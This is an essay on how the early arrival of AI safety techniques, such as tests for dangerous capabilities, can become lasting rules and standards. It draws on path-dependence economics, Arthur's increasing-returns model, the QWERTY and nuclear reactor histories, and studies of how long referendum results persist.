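# How the Early Arrival of AI Safety Techniques Shapes Standards and Industry Norms

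## When bringing a technique forward changes more than its date

Much AI safety research produces techniques for preventing AI systems from causing serious harm, such as ways of testing a model for dangerous abilities or training it to behave as its makers intend. The charities, governments and AI companies that fund this work want to know what their money changes. Often several groups are working on the same problem, so an extra team or grant brings a technique forward by some months rather than creating one that would never have existed. The value of those months depends partly on what other people decide during them. Legislators pass laws and companies settle their habits on timetables that have little to do with research, and they have to work with whatever techniques exist at the time.

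Many of these decisions concern frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A safety framework is a frontier developer's published policy on how it tests for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what safeguards it applies. The company writes the framework itself and can change it. A technical standard is a document agreed by a recognised outside body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, that sets out how to make, test or manage something. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but lawmakers sometimes refer to one instead of writing the technical detail themselves, which gives it legal weight.

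### A test finished in March, a rule written in June

Suppose researchers are developing a test of whether an AI model can help someone break into computer networks. An extra grant lets them finish it in March. Without the grant, a second team would have finished the same test in September. In June a regulator writes a rule requiring developers to test their models before release, and wants the rule to name a particular test.

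The speed-up is how much sooner extra work produces a technique than others would have produced it, which here is six months. The September date is part of the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the work or decision in question. An author can stipulate the counterfactual in an invented case, but nobody observes it in a real one, so every figure for a real speed-up is an estimate.

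In June, the regulator has the new test and names it in the rule. Without the grant, the regulator would have named an older questionnaire, the only option available, in which developers describe their own precautions. The grant would not have changed a rule written in January, when the test was not ready, or in November, when the test would have been ready anyway. The six months affect the rule only because June falls between March and September.

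### The case for counting only the months

A sceptic would say that this example is contrived, and that most safety work only produces results a little sooner than others would have. John Wentworth makes the general argument in his essay *Leading The Parade* (2024), where he compares many celebrated discoverers to the person who walks at the front of a parade. If that person turned down a side street, Wentworth supposes, the marchers behind would be confused for a moment and then continue along the route.

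Wentworth's main example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz developed independently at about the same time, so the world would have had it almost as soon if either one had not. Wentworth contrasts this with Claude Shannon's information theory. The main earlier work, by Nyquist and Hartley, was about twenty years old when Shannon took up the subject, and nobody else had made much progress from it. Wentworth therefore treats counterfactual impact as a matter of degree and asks "how many years would the discovery have been delayed?" Wentworth's impression is that the delay would have been fairly short for most major scientific discoveries.

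If that is right, a discovery's importance is a poor guide to the value of making it first. *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, a post on the Progress Forum, illustrates this with oxygen, which Scheele discovered in 1772 and Priestley discovered independently in 1774. The discovery mattered enormously, but on this accounting Scheele's personal contribution was what the world gained from having it two years early.

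People have applied the same reasoning to AI safety. A participant in *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that companies would probably have paid for interpretability research (the study of what goes on inside a model) without any safety movement, because customers do not want a black box. In the debate around *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one contributor held that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, and spent the interval on approaches better suited to small models. This objection is harsher than Wentworth's because it counts the downside of the speed-up as well as its modest benefit. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* adds that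 researchers who expect to hand much of alignment work (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend) over to AI systems should assign less counterfactual value to doing it by hand now.

It is debatable how long the delays would have been. A commenter on *Leading The Parade* doubted that more than about five people of Newton's time could have come up with calculus. If so few could have, the fact that two people discovered it simultaneously does not show that a third was close behind, and without both of them calculus might have arrived decades later.

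Even if the sceptic is right that a typical speed-up in AI safety is six months, the June rule still comes out differently, because it contains a test where it would have contained a questionnaire. This is a different kind of change from the familiar one in which discoveries build on one another. If the March test also lets researchers produce the next three tests six months sooner, the total gain may be large, but the same events happen half a year earlier.

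### Choices that outlast the months

Another commenter in the same discussion framed the reply to Wentworth in terms of substitutes. If two technologies do the same job, and accumulated experience makes whichever one people already use the better choice, then whoever gets there first can determine which one everyone uses for a long time. The commenter wondered whether electric cars could have taken off before petrol ones, and whether an early promoter of some lead-free way to raise the octane of fuel could have prevented a lot of brain damage. Someone replied by granting the point and asking for historical examples of people who had done this both successfully and intentionally. The request is fair, because the commenter's cases are guesses about what might have happened and don't show that the mechanism has worked in practice.

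Economists call a process path dependent when early events affect its long-run outcome instead of averaging out. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, explains that people's choices under temporary conditions can persist long after those conditions change, so present technology and preferences alone do not explain the result. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the article that brought the idea to wide attention, adds that the remote events may owe more to chance than to any systematic force. In the invented case, the temporary condition is that one test existed in June that otherwise would not have existed yet. Ten years later, the test and its rivals are all well known, and anyone could use any of them. If the rule still differs because of what was ready that June, the process is path dependent.

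Lock-in is a narrower idea: an adopted method stays in place because switching costs more than any single adopter gains, even if a better method exists. Suppose a better test appears in December, and switching to it would cost each developer $3 million. A developer that switched alone would gain only $1 million, because its auditors and customers would still expect results from the old test. If all the developers switched together, each would gain $5 million. So no developer switches alone, even though each would come out $2 million ahead if they all did. Economists have a formal model of how a small head start can grow into lock-in.

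Other writers define lock-in differently. A FindLaw account of the economic literature restricts it to cases where people know of something better and the costs of switching are not high, which would exclude many of the cases that interest a regulator. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) favours a much wider definition, under which a feature of society is locked in once uncertainty about its long-run outcome has fallen significantly, whatever the reason. For rules and testing methods, the definition based on switching costs is the most practical because those costs can be estimated. But it leaves out a common case, in which a rule lasts because legislators turn to other business and nobody proposes a change. Such a rule may be path dependent without being locked in.

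### What becomes of the early test

The regulator may adopt the March test and later replace it without difficulty. When a better test comes out in December, the regulator changes a line in an annex, and developers run the new test with the staff and software they already have. In that case, the grant provides some months of better testing and has no effect after that, so the sceptic's accounting is correct.

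The regulator might instead adopt the test and keep it. Developers build their procedures around it, nothing clearly better turns up, and ten years later the regulator still uses it instead of the questionnaire it would otherwise have adopted. If the test catches dangerous models that the questionnaire would have let through, having it ready six months earlier has produced ten years of benefit.

The remaining possibility is that the March test stays in the rule because of the cost of changing it, even though everyone can see that the December test is better. Whether the grant did harm then depends on what would have happened to the questionnaire without it. Developers might have clung to the questionnaire just as firmly, in which case the March test is still an improvement. But if the questionnaire was so plainly inadequate that the regulator would have replaced it with the December test,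 then the early arrival of the March test did lasting damage, because it was good enough to keep until December and beyond.

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis sort path dependence into three degrees by how much went wrong. It is first-degree when leaving the path would involve some expense or difficulty, but the path is as good as any other. It is second-degree when the path turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that when choosing it. It is third-degree when a better outcome was feasible and people could have recognised it, but they failed to get it. A regulator who names the March test in June with no idea that a better one will arrive in December is in the second-degree situation, and the choice is regrettable but not foolish. If the regulator knows that a better test is six months away, could wait with little harm, and names the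 March test anyway, the case is third-degree. If the March test can later be replaced without expense or difficulty, none of the three degrees applies, because the early choice does not constrain the later one.

Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that third-degree path dependence is common. They argue that people who can foresee a loss have a reason to look for ways to avoid it, and that if every way would cost more than it saved, no feasible improvement existed. They had in mind markets where the owner of a superior product can profit by persuading buyers to switch. A regulator earns nothing by correcting an old rule, so their optimism may be less justified for laws and standards.

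### The four conditions

For a speed-up to have a lasting effect on a rule, a standard or a company's practice, four things have to be true together.

1. A choice falls inside the time gained. The regulator writes the rule in June, and not in January or November. A longer speed-up has a better chance of spanning such a date, but a short one can do it.

2. The people choosing adopt the technique because it is ready. Being available is not enough by itself. If the regulator only ever names tests that the largest developers already use, and none of them uses the new one by June, the test might as well not exist yet.

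3. Without the early technique, they would have chosen something different. Perhaps the regulator would have postponed the rule until the second team finished in September, or would have left the choice of test open, with developers taking up the new one in the autumn. The same test then ends up in the same place, and only months separate the two histories.

4. The choice lasts. Switching costs may hold it in place, or plain inattention may. If the regulator reviews the rule every year and developers can change tests freely, the difference disappears at the next review.

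The permanence of a choice does not prove that its early arrival mattered, though the last two conditions are easy to confuse. Wentworth's essay contains a good warning against confusing them. In an industry that tends towards monopoly, a company can take the whole market by being first and then keep it, and Wentworth gives Facebook and Bell Telephone as examples. But if a rival would soon have built much the same thing and held the same position, the first company's head start decided little beyond who owned the monopoly.

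*The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) offers a way to distinguish the two. Persistence is the time *T* for which some feature of the world lasts, given that an event occurs. Contingency is the fraction of that time due to the event, Δ*T*/*T*, where Δ*T* is the time the event adds. Suppose that developers use the March test for ten years. If they would otherwise have started six months later and stopped on the same date, its contingency is 0.5/10, or 0.05. If they would otherwise have used the questionnaire throughout, Δ*T* is the full ten years and the contingency is 1. The speed-up is six months and the persistence is ten years in both cases, but the grant accounts for twenty times as much use of the test in the second. The value of that use depends on how much better the test is than whatever it displaced.

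This can happen without planning. A team can finish a test in March for its own reasons and find in June that a regulator wants exactly that test. Producing the effect deliberately is harder, because a funder has to decide before the work is done, and must guess both when the regulator will write the rule and what it would use if the test didn't exist.

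## How a small head start can decide which method wins

Suppose many AI companies, auditors and government agencies each have to choose between two tests for dangerous abilities. Half prefer test A, perhaps because it suits the software they already run, and half prefer test B. If they all followed their own preference, each test would end up with about half the users, and it wouldn't matter much which came first. The result is different if a test becomes more useful as more people use it, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. Brian Arthur worked out the consequences in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

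### Arthur's model

The adopters in Arthur's model arrive one at a time. Each has to choose a method on arrival, because its old equipment has worn out, and then keeps what it chose. Its payoff is its own liking for the method plus a bonus that grows with the number of earlier adopters of that method. The table below follows Puffert's numerical version of the model, except that each past adoption adds 0.2 to the payoff instead of 0.1. In the table, *a* and *b* are the numbers of adopters who have already chosen A and B.

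| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters who prefer A | 10 + 0.2*a* | 8 + 0.2*b* |
| Adopters who prefer B | 8 + 0.2*a* | 10 + 0.2*b* |

At first, everyone follows their own taste, since a payoff of 10 is higher than 8. An observer who knows all the payoffs still can't predict the order in which people will arrive. Arthur therefore treats each arrival's type as a fair coin toss, so A's lead over B goes up or down by one at random.

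Suppose A gets ten ahead. Someone who prefers B compares 8 + 0.2*a* with 10 + 0.2*b* and finds them equal, because *a* is larger than *b* by ten. (Assume that ties go to the more popular method.) From then on everyone chooses A, even people who prefer B, and each adoption adds to A's lead. The same happens in reverse if B gets ten ahead. Mathematicians call these two points absorbing barriers, because the lead can rise or fall between them but never comes back after reaching one. Their distance from zero is the strength of people's preference divided by the bonus from each adoption, here 2/0.2 = 10.

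The chance that A wins depends only on its current lead. Write *P*(*d*) for that chance when A leads by *d*. The next arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead, so *P*(*d*) is the average of *P*(*d* − 1) and *P*(*d* + 1), which means that it rises in a straight line. It is 0 when A is ten behind and 1 when A is ten ahead, so

*P*(*d*) = (10 + *d*)/20.

A has a 50% chance of winning from an even start and a 13/20, or 65%, chance with a lead of three adopters. That lead is small in a contest that takes an average of 100 arrivals to settle from an even start.

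A method that is ready first gains such a lead even if nobody likes it better. If A is available six months before B, everyone who has to choose during those months takes A, including people who would have preferred B. If three people choose in that time, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 65%. If ten do, A wins before B appears. In this model, the length of a head start matters only because it affects how many people choose during it.

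A head start helps an inferior method just as much. Suppose B is worth one point more to everybody than in the table. Adopters who prefer A now choose B once it leads by five, while those who prefer B choose A only once it leads by fifteen. A wins 25% of the time from an even start and 40% of the time with a lead of three. The lead again adds 15 percentage points, this time to the chance that everyone ends up with the worse method.

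Arthur contrasts this with methods that lose their appeal as more people use them. Hydroelectric power, for example, gets more expensive as builders use up the good dam sites. When both options behave like that, people move away from whichever gets ahead, and in the model the market ends up evenly split whatever the order of arrival. But with increasing returns, a small subsidy to B after A has won achieves nothing, because A's advantage widens with every new adopter. Because "timing becomes all-important", Arthur advises a government with a clear favourite to support it at the outset.

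### The same lead in a small crowd and a large one

People in this model respond to the difference in numbers, so a lead of three has the same value at 3 to 0 as at 53 to 50. Real people might respond to proportions instead. For example, a company that asks around about which test to use will probably hear about each one in proportion to how many people use it.

The Pólya urn is the standard model of how a small head start can decide the winner. An urn contains red and black balls. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats this indefinitely. The proportion of red balls eventually settles at a value that depends on chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final proportion is equally likely, so red has a 50% chance of a lasting majority. If it starts with two red balls and one black, the probability density of a final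 red share *x* is 2*x*, and red's chance of a lasting majority rises to 1 − (1/2)², or 75%.

Starting with 11 red balls and 10 black gives red a 59% chance, and starting with 101 and 100 gives it 53%. Red is one ball ahead each time. The extra ball adds 25 percentage points when there are only two others in the urn, 9 points when there are twenty, and 3 points when there are two hundred. (In general, the final share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of balls.)

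In the urn model, the minority method never disappears, because black always keeps some share of the balls. A regulator who later decided that this method was better could still find people who knew how to use it. In Arthur's model, nobody new takes up the losing method, and the people who know it eventually retire.

Both models work best with many adopters, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If they are the only adopters who count, they may all have chosen before either method gets ten adopters ahead. Strong increasing returns would bring the barriers closer, though. If the barriers were at a lead of three adopters, a method that was one ahead would have a 67% chance of winning.

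### Why a safety method might gain from use

These models assume increasing returns, but whether a safety method has them depends on the method. Arthur expects them mainly because of learning by using. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved rapidly once designers had experience of them in the air. A test for dangerous abilities should improve similarly as early users find ambiguous questions and tasks that a model can pass by cheating. These lessons help the test keep its lead only if they are specific to it. If they apply to any test and the users publish them, rival tests benefit too.

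Compatibility matters a great deal for some safety methods and hardly at all for others. A regulator can compare two models directly only if both have taken the same test, so each developer that uses a test makes it more useful to the rest. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compares an organisation's information channels and codes, which it needs to function, to long-lived machinery. A common format for reporting test results is such a code. By contrast, a company can train its models on human feedback whatever its rivals do, though it may still gain from software that others have written and staff who learned the method elsewhere.

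Expectations can add to the effect. If developers expect the regulator to name test A, they prepare for test A, and the regulator then finds that most of them already use it. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, adds that rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. A head start can therefore matter even when people think ahead.

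Some safety methods may have diminishing returns. Once everyone uses the same published questions, they are likely to end up in the training data for new models, and a good score then means less. Attackers also have a reason to study a safeguard that every company uses. Increasing returns therefore seem most likely for testing software, procedures and reporting formats, and least likely for a fixed set of questions. This is reasoning by analogy, since economists' evidence comes from things like railways, video recorders and pest control.

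Political influence is another possible source of increasing returns. In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for a conference of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Callander (2025) argues that first movers in the market are also first movers in politics. Companies that enter early grow early, gaining employees, money and public sympathy, all of which can bring politicians votes. If a newcomer with a different technical approach threatens to overtake them, they can lobby for standards that favour their own. Newcomers anticipate this and stay close to the established approach, hoping to win in the market without giving the incumbents a technical difference to lobby against. Whatever the first companies happened to try then becomes the only approach that anyone pursues. Callander considers this worse than lock-in through learning, where the early method at least improves with use.

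The chapter is a short theoretical sketch. Its evidence that market value turns into political power is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. Callander writes about the companies' technology in general, so applying the argument to safety methods is an extrapolation. A developer that has built its procedures around one test has a reason to lobby for that test, because its rivals would still have to adopt it. But the developer may have a stronger reason to lobby for whichever test is easiest to pass.

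Callander's argument also gives a reason to want good tests early. Regulators have to learn which rules are right before the industry becomes strong enough to block them, and an earlier test could let them learn sooner.

### The keyboard

The QWERTY keyboard is the most famous example of a head start producing a lasting standard. Christopher Sholes designed it partly to stop the keys of an early typewriter from jamming, and Remington began producing it commercially in 1873. Typewriters soon stopped using the mechanism that jammed. In David's account, as Puffert summarises it, QWERTY then beat its rivals largely because typing schools and manuals happened to teach eight-finger touch typing on it first. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire trained typists, and learners chose QWERTY because offices had the machines.

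August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a rival keyboard layout in 1936. David repeated a claim from wartime US Navy experiments that retraining a typist on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within about ten days. If that were true, offices worldwide would have passed up an easy gain for decades. Liebowitz and Margolis classify this as a claim of third-degree path dependence, the kind in which people could have recognised and reached a better outcome but did not.

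Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the claim that QWERTY is inferior, and in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) they found virtually no evidence for it. *Typing Errors*, their 1996 article in Reason, describes their long search for the Navy report, which they finally found at an organisation called Dvorak International. In the Navy's study, fourteen typists who retrained on the Dvorak keyboard went from 32 words a minute to 56, a gain of 75%, while eighteen who had further training on QWERTY gained only 28%. But the investigators compared the first and last tests for the Dvorak typists, and the averages of the first four and last four tests for the QWERTY typists, so some of the QWERTY group's early improvement counted as part of its starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that averaging the first four tests was enough by itself to cut QWERTY's measured gain by almost half. According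 to a later investigator, Earle Strong, Dvorak conducted the experiment himself, and he owned the patent on the keyboard.

The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis prefer put Dvorak's advantage at between 2% and 6%, and the ergonomics expert Donald Norman has estimated it at about 10%. Puffert accepts that neither would justify switching. So the keyboard is poor evidence that people get stuck with a much worse method when they could easily change.

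QWERTY may still be good evidence that an early advantage can decide which method wins. Liebowitz and Margolis show that typists on other keyboards won well-known speed contests, which undermines a popular story that QWERTY owed its success to one contest in Cincinnati in 1888. But David's explanation rests on the typing schools, and Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never addressed it. They argue that makers of rival machines could have offered training, but don't show that any did. If David is right about the schools, QWERTY won because of its early advantage, but the choice did little harm. Of the three degrees, that makes it a first-degree case, or a mild second-degree one if the small disadvantage only became clear later.

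Some evidence suggests that markets rarely lock in an inferior product. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who found no case of participants staying with an inferior product in their laboratory experiments. A head start can also fail. Liebowitz and Margolis recount that Sony launched its Betamax video recorder in April 1975 and had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format reached American shops in the summer of 1977 and was outselling Betamax within months. VHS could record for four hours and Betamax for only two, and Sony's lead did not stop people who wanted longer recordings from choosing VHS.

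Regulation can make a poor method harder to remove. Britain's railways kept using small, antiquated coal wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Scott that replacing them would have cut operating costs by about 56%. But collieries owned many of the wagons, and government rules made the railways either carry them at set rates or pay their owners heavy compensation. The railways stopped using them only after the state had nationalised the coal and rail industries. Liebowitz and Margolis expect people to correct a costly mistake if there is a way to do so, but in this case the law had made correcting it unprofitable.

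### Light-water reactors

In nuclear power, the light-water reactor gained an early technical lead that rules later protected. It cools its core with ordinary water, while other designs use gas, heavy water or molten salt. Light-water reactors lead the industry today, but according to Nuclear Engineering International, gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power.

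Robin Cowan explained the reversal in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). As Puffert summarises the argument, engineers had already developed light-water reactors to drive submarines. During the Cold War, showing that nuclear technology had peaceful uses was of great political value, and this mattered more than finding the most efficient design, so the submarine reactor became the basis for civilian power stations. Each new plant then added to engineers' experience with light water, which made it the sensible choice for the next plant even after the Cold War urgency had passed. Of the historical cases here, this is the closest to the invented test that was finished in March, because people in a hurry took a design they could use at once.

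It is harder to say whether they ended up with a worse reactor. Cowan argued that there are scientific and engineering reasons to think other designs might have been better with the same amount of development. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) goes further, claiming that light water blocked solutions that were both safer and more economical. Cowan's version is easier to defend because the alternatives were never developed as much. Arthur noticed the same difficulty with steam cars. If a technology improves with use, the winner's better performance today does not show that it was the better choice at the start.

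Licensing also came to favour light water. In the United States, a company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build and run a reactor, and the two established routes are Part 50 and Part 52 of the federal regulations. Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) describes both as largely tailored to the large light-water plants that make up the existing fleet, and the NRC acknowledges that it built Part 50 around light-water technology. Companies with gas-cooled or molten-salt designs therefore met requirements that made little sense for their reactors and, as Nuclear Engineering International (2026) indicates, could need numerous exemptions, an expense that companies with light-water designs did not have.

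In Arthur's model, a rule that penalizes one method works like a head start for the other. If the rule takes one point from everyone who chooses B, A wins from an even start 75% of the time, the same chance that a lead of five adopters would give it without the rule. A regulator can create this advantage unintentionally, by writing requirements that are sensible for the only design anyone is building but make the next one harder to introduce.

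The American licensing rules can't explain how light-water reactors got ahead, because regulators wrote them for a design that already led. The rules also can't fully explain why light-water reactors stayed ahead, since they lead among plants under construction worldwide, including in countries where the NRC has no authority. No one knows how much the rules added to the advantage of experience.

Changing them took a long time. In 2019 Congress instructed the NRC to write a framework that would suit any type of reactor. The NRC finished it, as Part 53, in March 2026, and it took effect on 29 April. Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026) notes that the NRC finished more than a year ahead of the legal deadline. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that companies can still use the old routes instead. A company with a molten-salt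 reactor can now apply without asking for a long list of exemptions, but it still has to compete with a design that has decades of operating experience.

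## How much an earlier arrival is worth

Arthur's model suits a method that many companies adopt one after another, but a law usually depends on a single decision. Legislators attend to a subject for a few months, choose a proposal that is ready, and may not come back to it for years. Political scientists call such a period a policy window, when attention, political will and an available proposal make a policy change possible. Researchers can rarely predict when the next one will open. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers gives an idea of what an earlier technique is worth in that situation.

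### Six months or four years

Suppose windows open exactly every four years, but the researchers don't know when the next one is due. A grant gets a technique ready in March instead of September. There is a one in eight chance that a window opens during those six months. If one does, legislators adopt the technique four years sooner, because without the grant they would have had to wait for the following window. If none does, the grant doesn't change the adoption date. The average gain is therefore one eighth of four years, or six months, the same as the time the grant saved in development.

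The result is the same if windows are irregular. If an average of λ windows open each year, and a window is equally likely to open in any month however long ago the last one was, the average wait from any date is 1/λ years. Legislators who adopt the technique at the first window after it is ready will do so on average 1/λ years after March with the grant, and 1/λ years after September without it. The grant therefore brings adoption forward by an average of Δ, the speed-up in years, whatever the value of λ.

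Take λ = 0.25, or one window every four years on average, and Δ = 0.5. The chance that at least one window opens between March and September is

1 − e^(−λΔ) = 1 − e^(−0.125),

which is about 12%. When this happens, the technique becomes law about 4.3 years earlier than it otherwise would have. (The figure is a little over four years because, without the grant, the four-year average wait only starts in September.) Multiplying 12% by 4.3 years gives half a year again.

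When windows are rare, the gain from speed is riskier but no larger on average. Missing a window means a longer wait, but a window is also less likely to fall in the six months, and the two effects cancel out. Without windows, the grant would produce a certain gain of six months. With them, it has about a one-in-eight chance of gaining more than four years, and otherwise gains nothing. A funder with a hundred such projects can treat the two cases as much the same, but a funder with one project should expect to see no effect on the law.

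Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, finds something similar on a far larger scale. Ord uses the word "advancement" for a change that makes everything happen earlier by a time δ*t* and leaves the course of events otherwise the same. (He keeps "speed-up" for a lasting increase in the pace of progress, which is a different idea.) If history ends at a fixed date, the gain from an advancement is roughly

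(*v*_end − *v*_now) × δ*t*,

where *v* is the value of a year. The length of the future does not appear in the formula. In the same way, a technique that produces nothing before legislators adopt it and a constant benefit afterwards gains Δ years of benefit from arriving early, whether it then stays useful for fifty years or five hundred.

Ord also considers the case where the end date comes earlier by the same amount, which removes this gain. If having a test in March also lets researchers replace it six months sooner, the test is in use for no longer than before. The grant is then beneficial only if the later tests are better than the early ones.

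### When a rival takes the window

The gain can exceed Δ only if missing a window does more harm than the wait for the next one. This happens when a rival method is adopted in that window and stays in place, or when no further window comes.

Suppose that, without the grant, a rival would take half of the windows that open between March and September, and would hold the place for 20 years each time. In the other half, legislators would adopt nothing and the technique would get in at the next window. After the 20 years, assume that events continue in the same way with or without the grant. Let *p* be the chance of a window in the gap, *r* the share of those windows that the rival takes, *H* the number of years it holds the place, and *q* its quality, where 1 means as good as the technique and 0 means worthless. The expected gain, in years of full benefit from the technique, is

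(1 − *r*)Δ + *p* × *r* × *H* × (1 − *q*).

The term on the left covers the cases where no rival takes the place and the grant is worth its usual six months. The other term is the technique's advantage over the rival during the years when the rival would have been in force. With *p* = 0.12, *r* = 0.5 and *H* = 20, the answer depends heavily on how good the rival is.

| Quality of the rival | Expected gain from a six-month speed-up |
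|---|---|
| Worthless | 1.4 years |
| 70% as good | 0.6 years |
| Equally good | 0.25 years |
| 30% better | −0.1 years |

When the rival is worthless, the grant is worth almost three times as much as a simple count of the months. But legislators seldom write something worthless into law, and when the rival is 70% as good, most of the extra gain disappears. Once the rival is more than about 79% as good, the grant is worth less than six months, because the rival would have provided much of the same benefit anyway. If the rival is more than about 21% better, the grant does harm on average, because it keeps the better method out for 20 years.

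A funder often can't tell which method is better. If the rival is equally likely to be 30% worse or 30% better, the average gain is 0.25 years, the same as for an equally good rival. The 20 years add nothing to the average because the possible benefit and harm cancel out. Forethought makes a related point about the objection that the effects of our actions "wash out" over long periods. It argues that to answer the objection, an effect must not only be path dependent and extremely persistent but also change the expected value of the future in a predictable direction. Forethought is discussing effects that last about as long as civilisation, but predictability matters just as much over 20 years.

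The same formula applies when no further window comes, because a place that stays empty for 20 years is equivalent to one held for 20 years by a worthless rival. If there is no rival, but one in ten of the windows in the gap would be the last for 20 years, the expected gain is about 0.7 years.

Most of these inputs are very hard to estimate for a real technique. But the 20-year figure is a claim about how long political choices last, and there is some good evidence on that.

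### What happened after close votes

In 2023, Oregon had an income tax and neighbouring Washington did not. Freitas-Groff (2023) attributed the difference to choices voters had made nearly a century before, and asked whether the effects of such choices typically last that long.

Freitas-Groff compared referendums that narrowly passed with ones that narrowly failed, using only results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Popular policies are more likely both to pass and to survive, so comparing all policies that passed with all that failed would mix the effect of the vote with the effect of popularity. A measure with 50.4% of the vote is probably much like one with 49.6%, and small accidents decide which of them passes. If the two groups have different histories afterwards, the result of the vote is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity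 design.

One study covers more than 800 US state policies put to close referendums since 1900. Passing a referendum raises the chance that the policy is in operation 20, 40 or even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023). At 100 years, just under 80% of the narrow winners are in force, compared with just under 40% of the narrow losers. Many of the losers pass at a later attempt in the first few years or decades, but few do after that.

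If the gap stays at 40 points or more for the first century, a narrow win adds at least 40 years of operation, on average, over that time. Freitas-Groff thinks the full figure is probably at least 100 years, because the gap closes slowly in the later decades. That estimate is less certain because it extrapolates beyond the data.

Charities that fund political campaigns have usually assumed much less, typically that passing a policy keeps it in place for about five extra years or brings it forward by about five. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, estimated with a lot of uncertainty that one campaign group had brought regulation of American coal plants forward by 18 months. These estimates apply the sceptic's accounting to laws. Freitas-Groff concludes that the usual assumption is too low by more than a factor of ten.

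One reader objected that a charity might choose a short period on purpose, to allow for the chance that a policy loses its importance while still in force. Freitas-Groff agreed that the length of the period and the yearly benefit can't be chosen independently. He was open to using 50 to 100 years instead of 150 for this reason, but he still considered five to ten years far too short.

These results cast doubt on the assumption that legislators adopt a technique at the first window after it is ready. More than 60% of the referendum measures that narrowly lost were not in force a century later, so for most of them the defeat was more than a short delay. If missing a window sets a safety technique back as much as a narrow defeat sets back a referendum measure, a 12% chance of gaining 40 years is worth almost five years, about ten times the six-month speed-up. This estimate is probably much too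 high, because the technique would have to stay useful for a century, but it shows roughly how much the assumption about the next window matters.

### Why the results last

Freitas-Groff found that a policy's impact made no difference to its persistence, whether measured by a subjective rating or by official forecasts of its effect on public finances. This is evidence against the idea that old policies survive because they are too trivial for anyone to bother with. Leaving out policies that had arguably become obsolete made the effect larger, because states often repeal obsolete laws.

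His explanation is that people stop paying attention to the policies. A question tends to reach the ballot when interest in it is unusually high. Interest then falls back towards normal, and few people care enough to repeal a measure that passed or revive one that failed. Stanford IRiSS's short account of the research, *Zach Freitas-Groff*, calls the cause "time-varying political interest". Freitas-Groff found no evidence that voters changed their minds in response to a policy, or that policies created their own support over time. According to the abstract on Marginal Revolution, many policies are in place or absent "for reasons unrelated to the electorate's current preferences".

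This is path dependence without lock-in, since a forgotten law can last even if it would be easy to change. Likewise, a safety technique that is easy to replace won't necessarily be replaced quickly, because somebody still has to put the question back on the agenda.

The effect was a little smaller for policies that affected many people directly or had received a lot of news coverage before the election season. AI gets a lot of attention now, so legislators may reopen the main provisions of an AI law more readily than they would a typical referendum measure. They are less likely to be interested in the choice between two tests in a technical annex. If public attention has the same effect on technical details, those details could outlast the law's main provisions.

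Close elections can also have lasting effects, but because somebody defends the result, whereas a referendum result can last because nobody challenges it. LSE (2015), a research blog at the London School of Economics, describes how a candidate who barely wins a legislative seat gains the advantages of incumbency and often keeps the seat for a long time. Such legislators continue to vote much as they did at the start, even if their district disagrees with many of their positions.

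### When the losers try again

Missing a chance does less harm if somebody is ready to try again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) studies this in 1,640 referendums on paying to preserve open land, which 1,031 American municipalities held between 1988 and 2012. It uses a regression discontinuity design, comparing places where a measure barely failed with places where one barely passed.

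Over the next five years, places where a land-preservation referendum narrowly failed held on average about 0.47 more such referendums than places where one narrowly passed, and they passed about 0.28 more. Gill and colleagues infer that nearly half of the losing municipalities tried again and over a quarter succeeded. But these figures are differences between the two groups, and some of the difference could come from winning municipalities that were satisfied and stopped holding referendums.

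Support often grew between attempts. When a measure failed by less than ten points and the municipality tried again within five years, the margin improved by about 11 points on average. Voters may have become used to the idea, or the earlier vote may have been an unusually bad result for a measure that already had more support. The data don't show which explanation is right.

Even so, Gill and colleagues note that the losers' funding for land conservation never caught up, on average, with that of the places that had won at once. The data also don't record whether a later vote concerned the same piece of land. A town that lost a vote on buying a farm and won one three years later may have bought a different farm because the first had gone to a developer.

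This study's results are fairly consistent with Freitas-Groff's, although they seem contradictory at first. Proposals that narrowly lost in his data also had many successes in the early years, and the share in force levelled off at just under 40%. A success rate of over a quarter within five years fits that pattern. The land campaigns show how much depends on persistent advocates. In the window calculation, a technique backed by an organised group is much more likely to be written into law at the next opportunity, which brings the value of the speed-up back towards six months.

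### Significance, persistence and contingency

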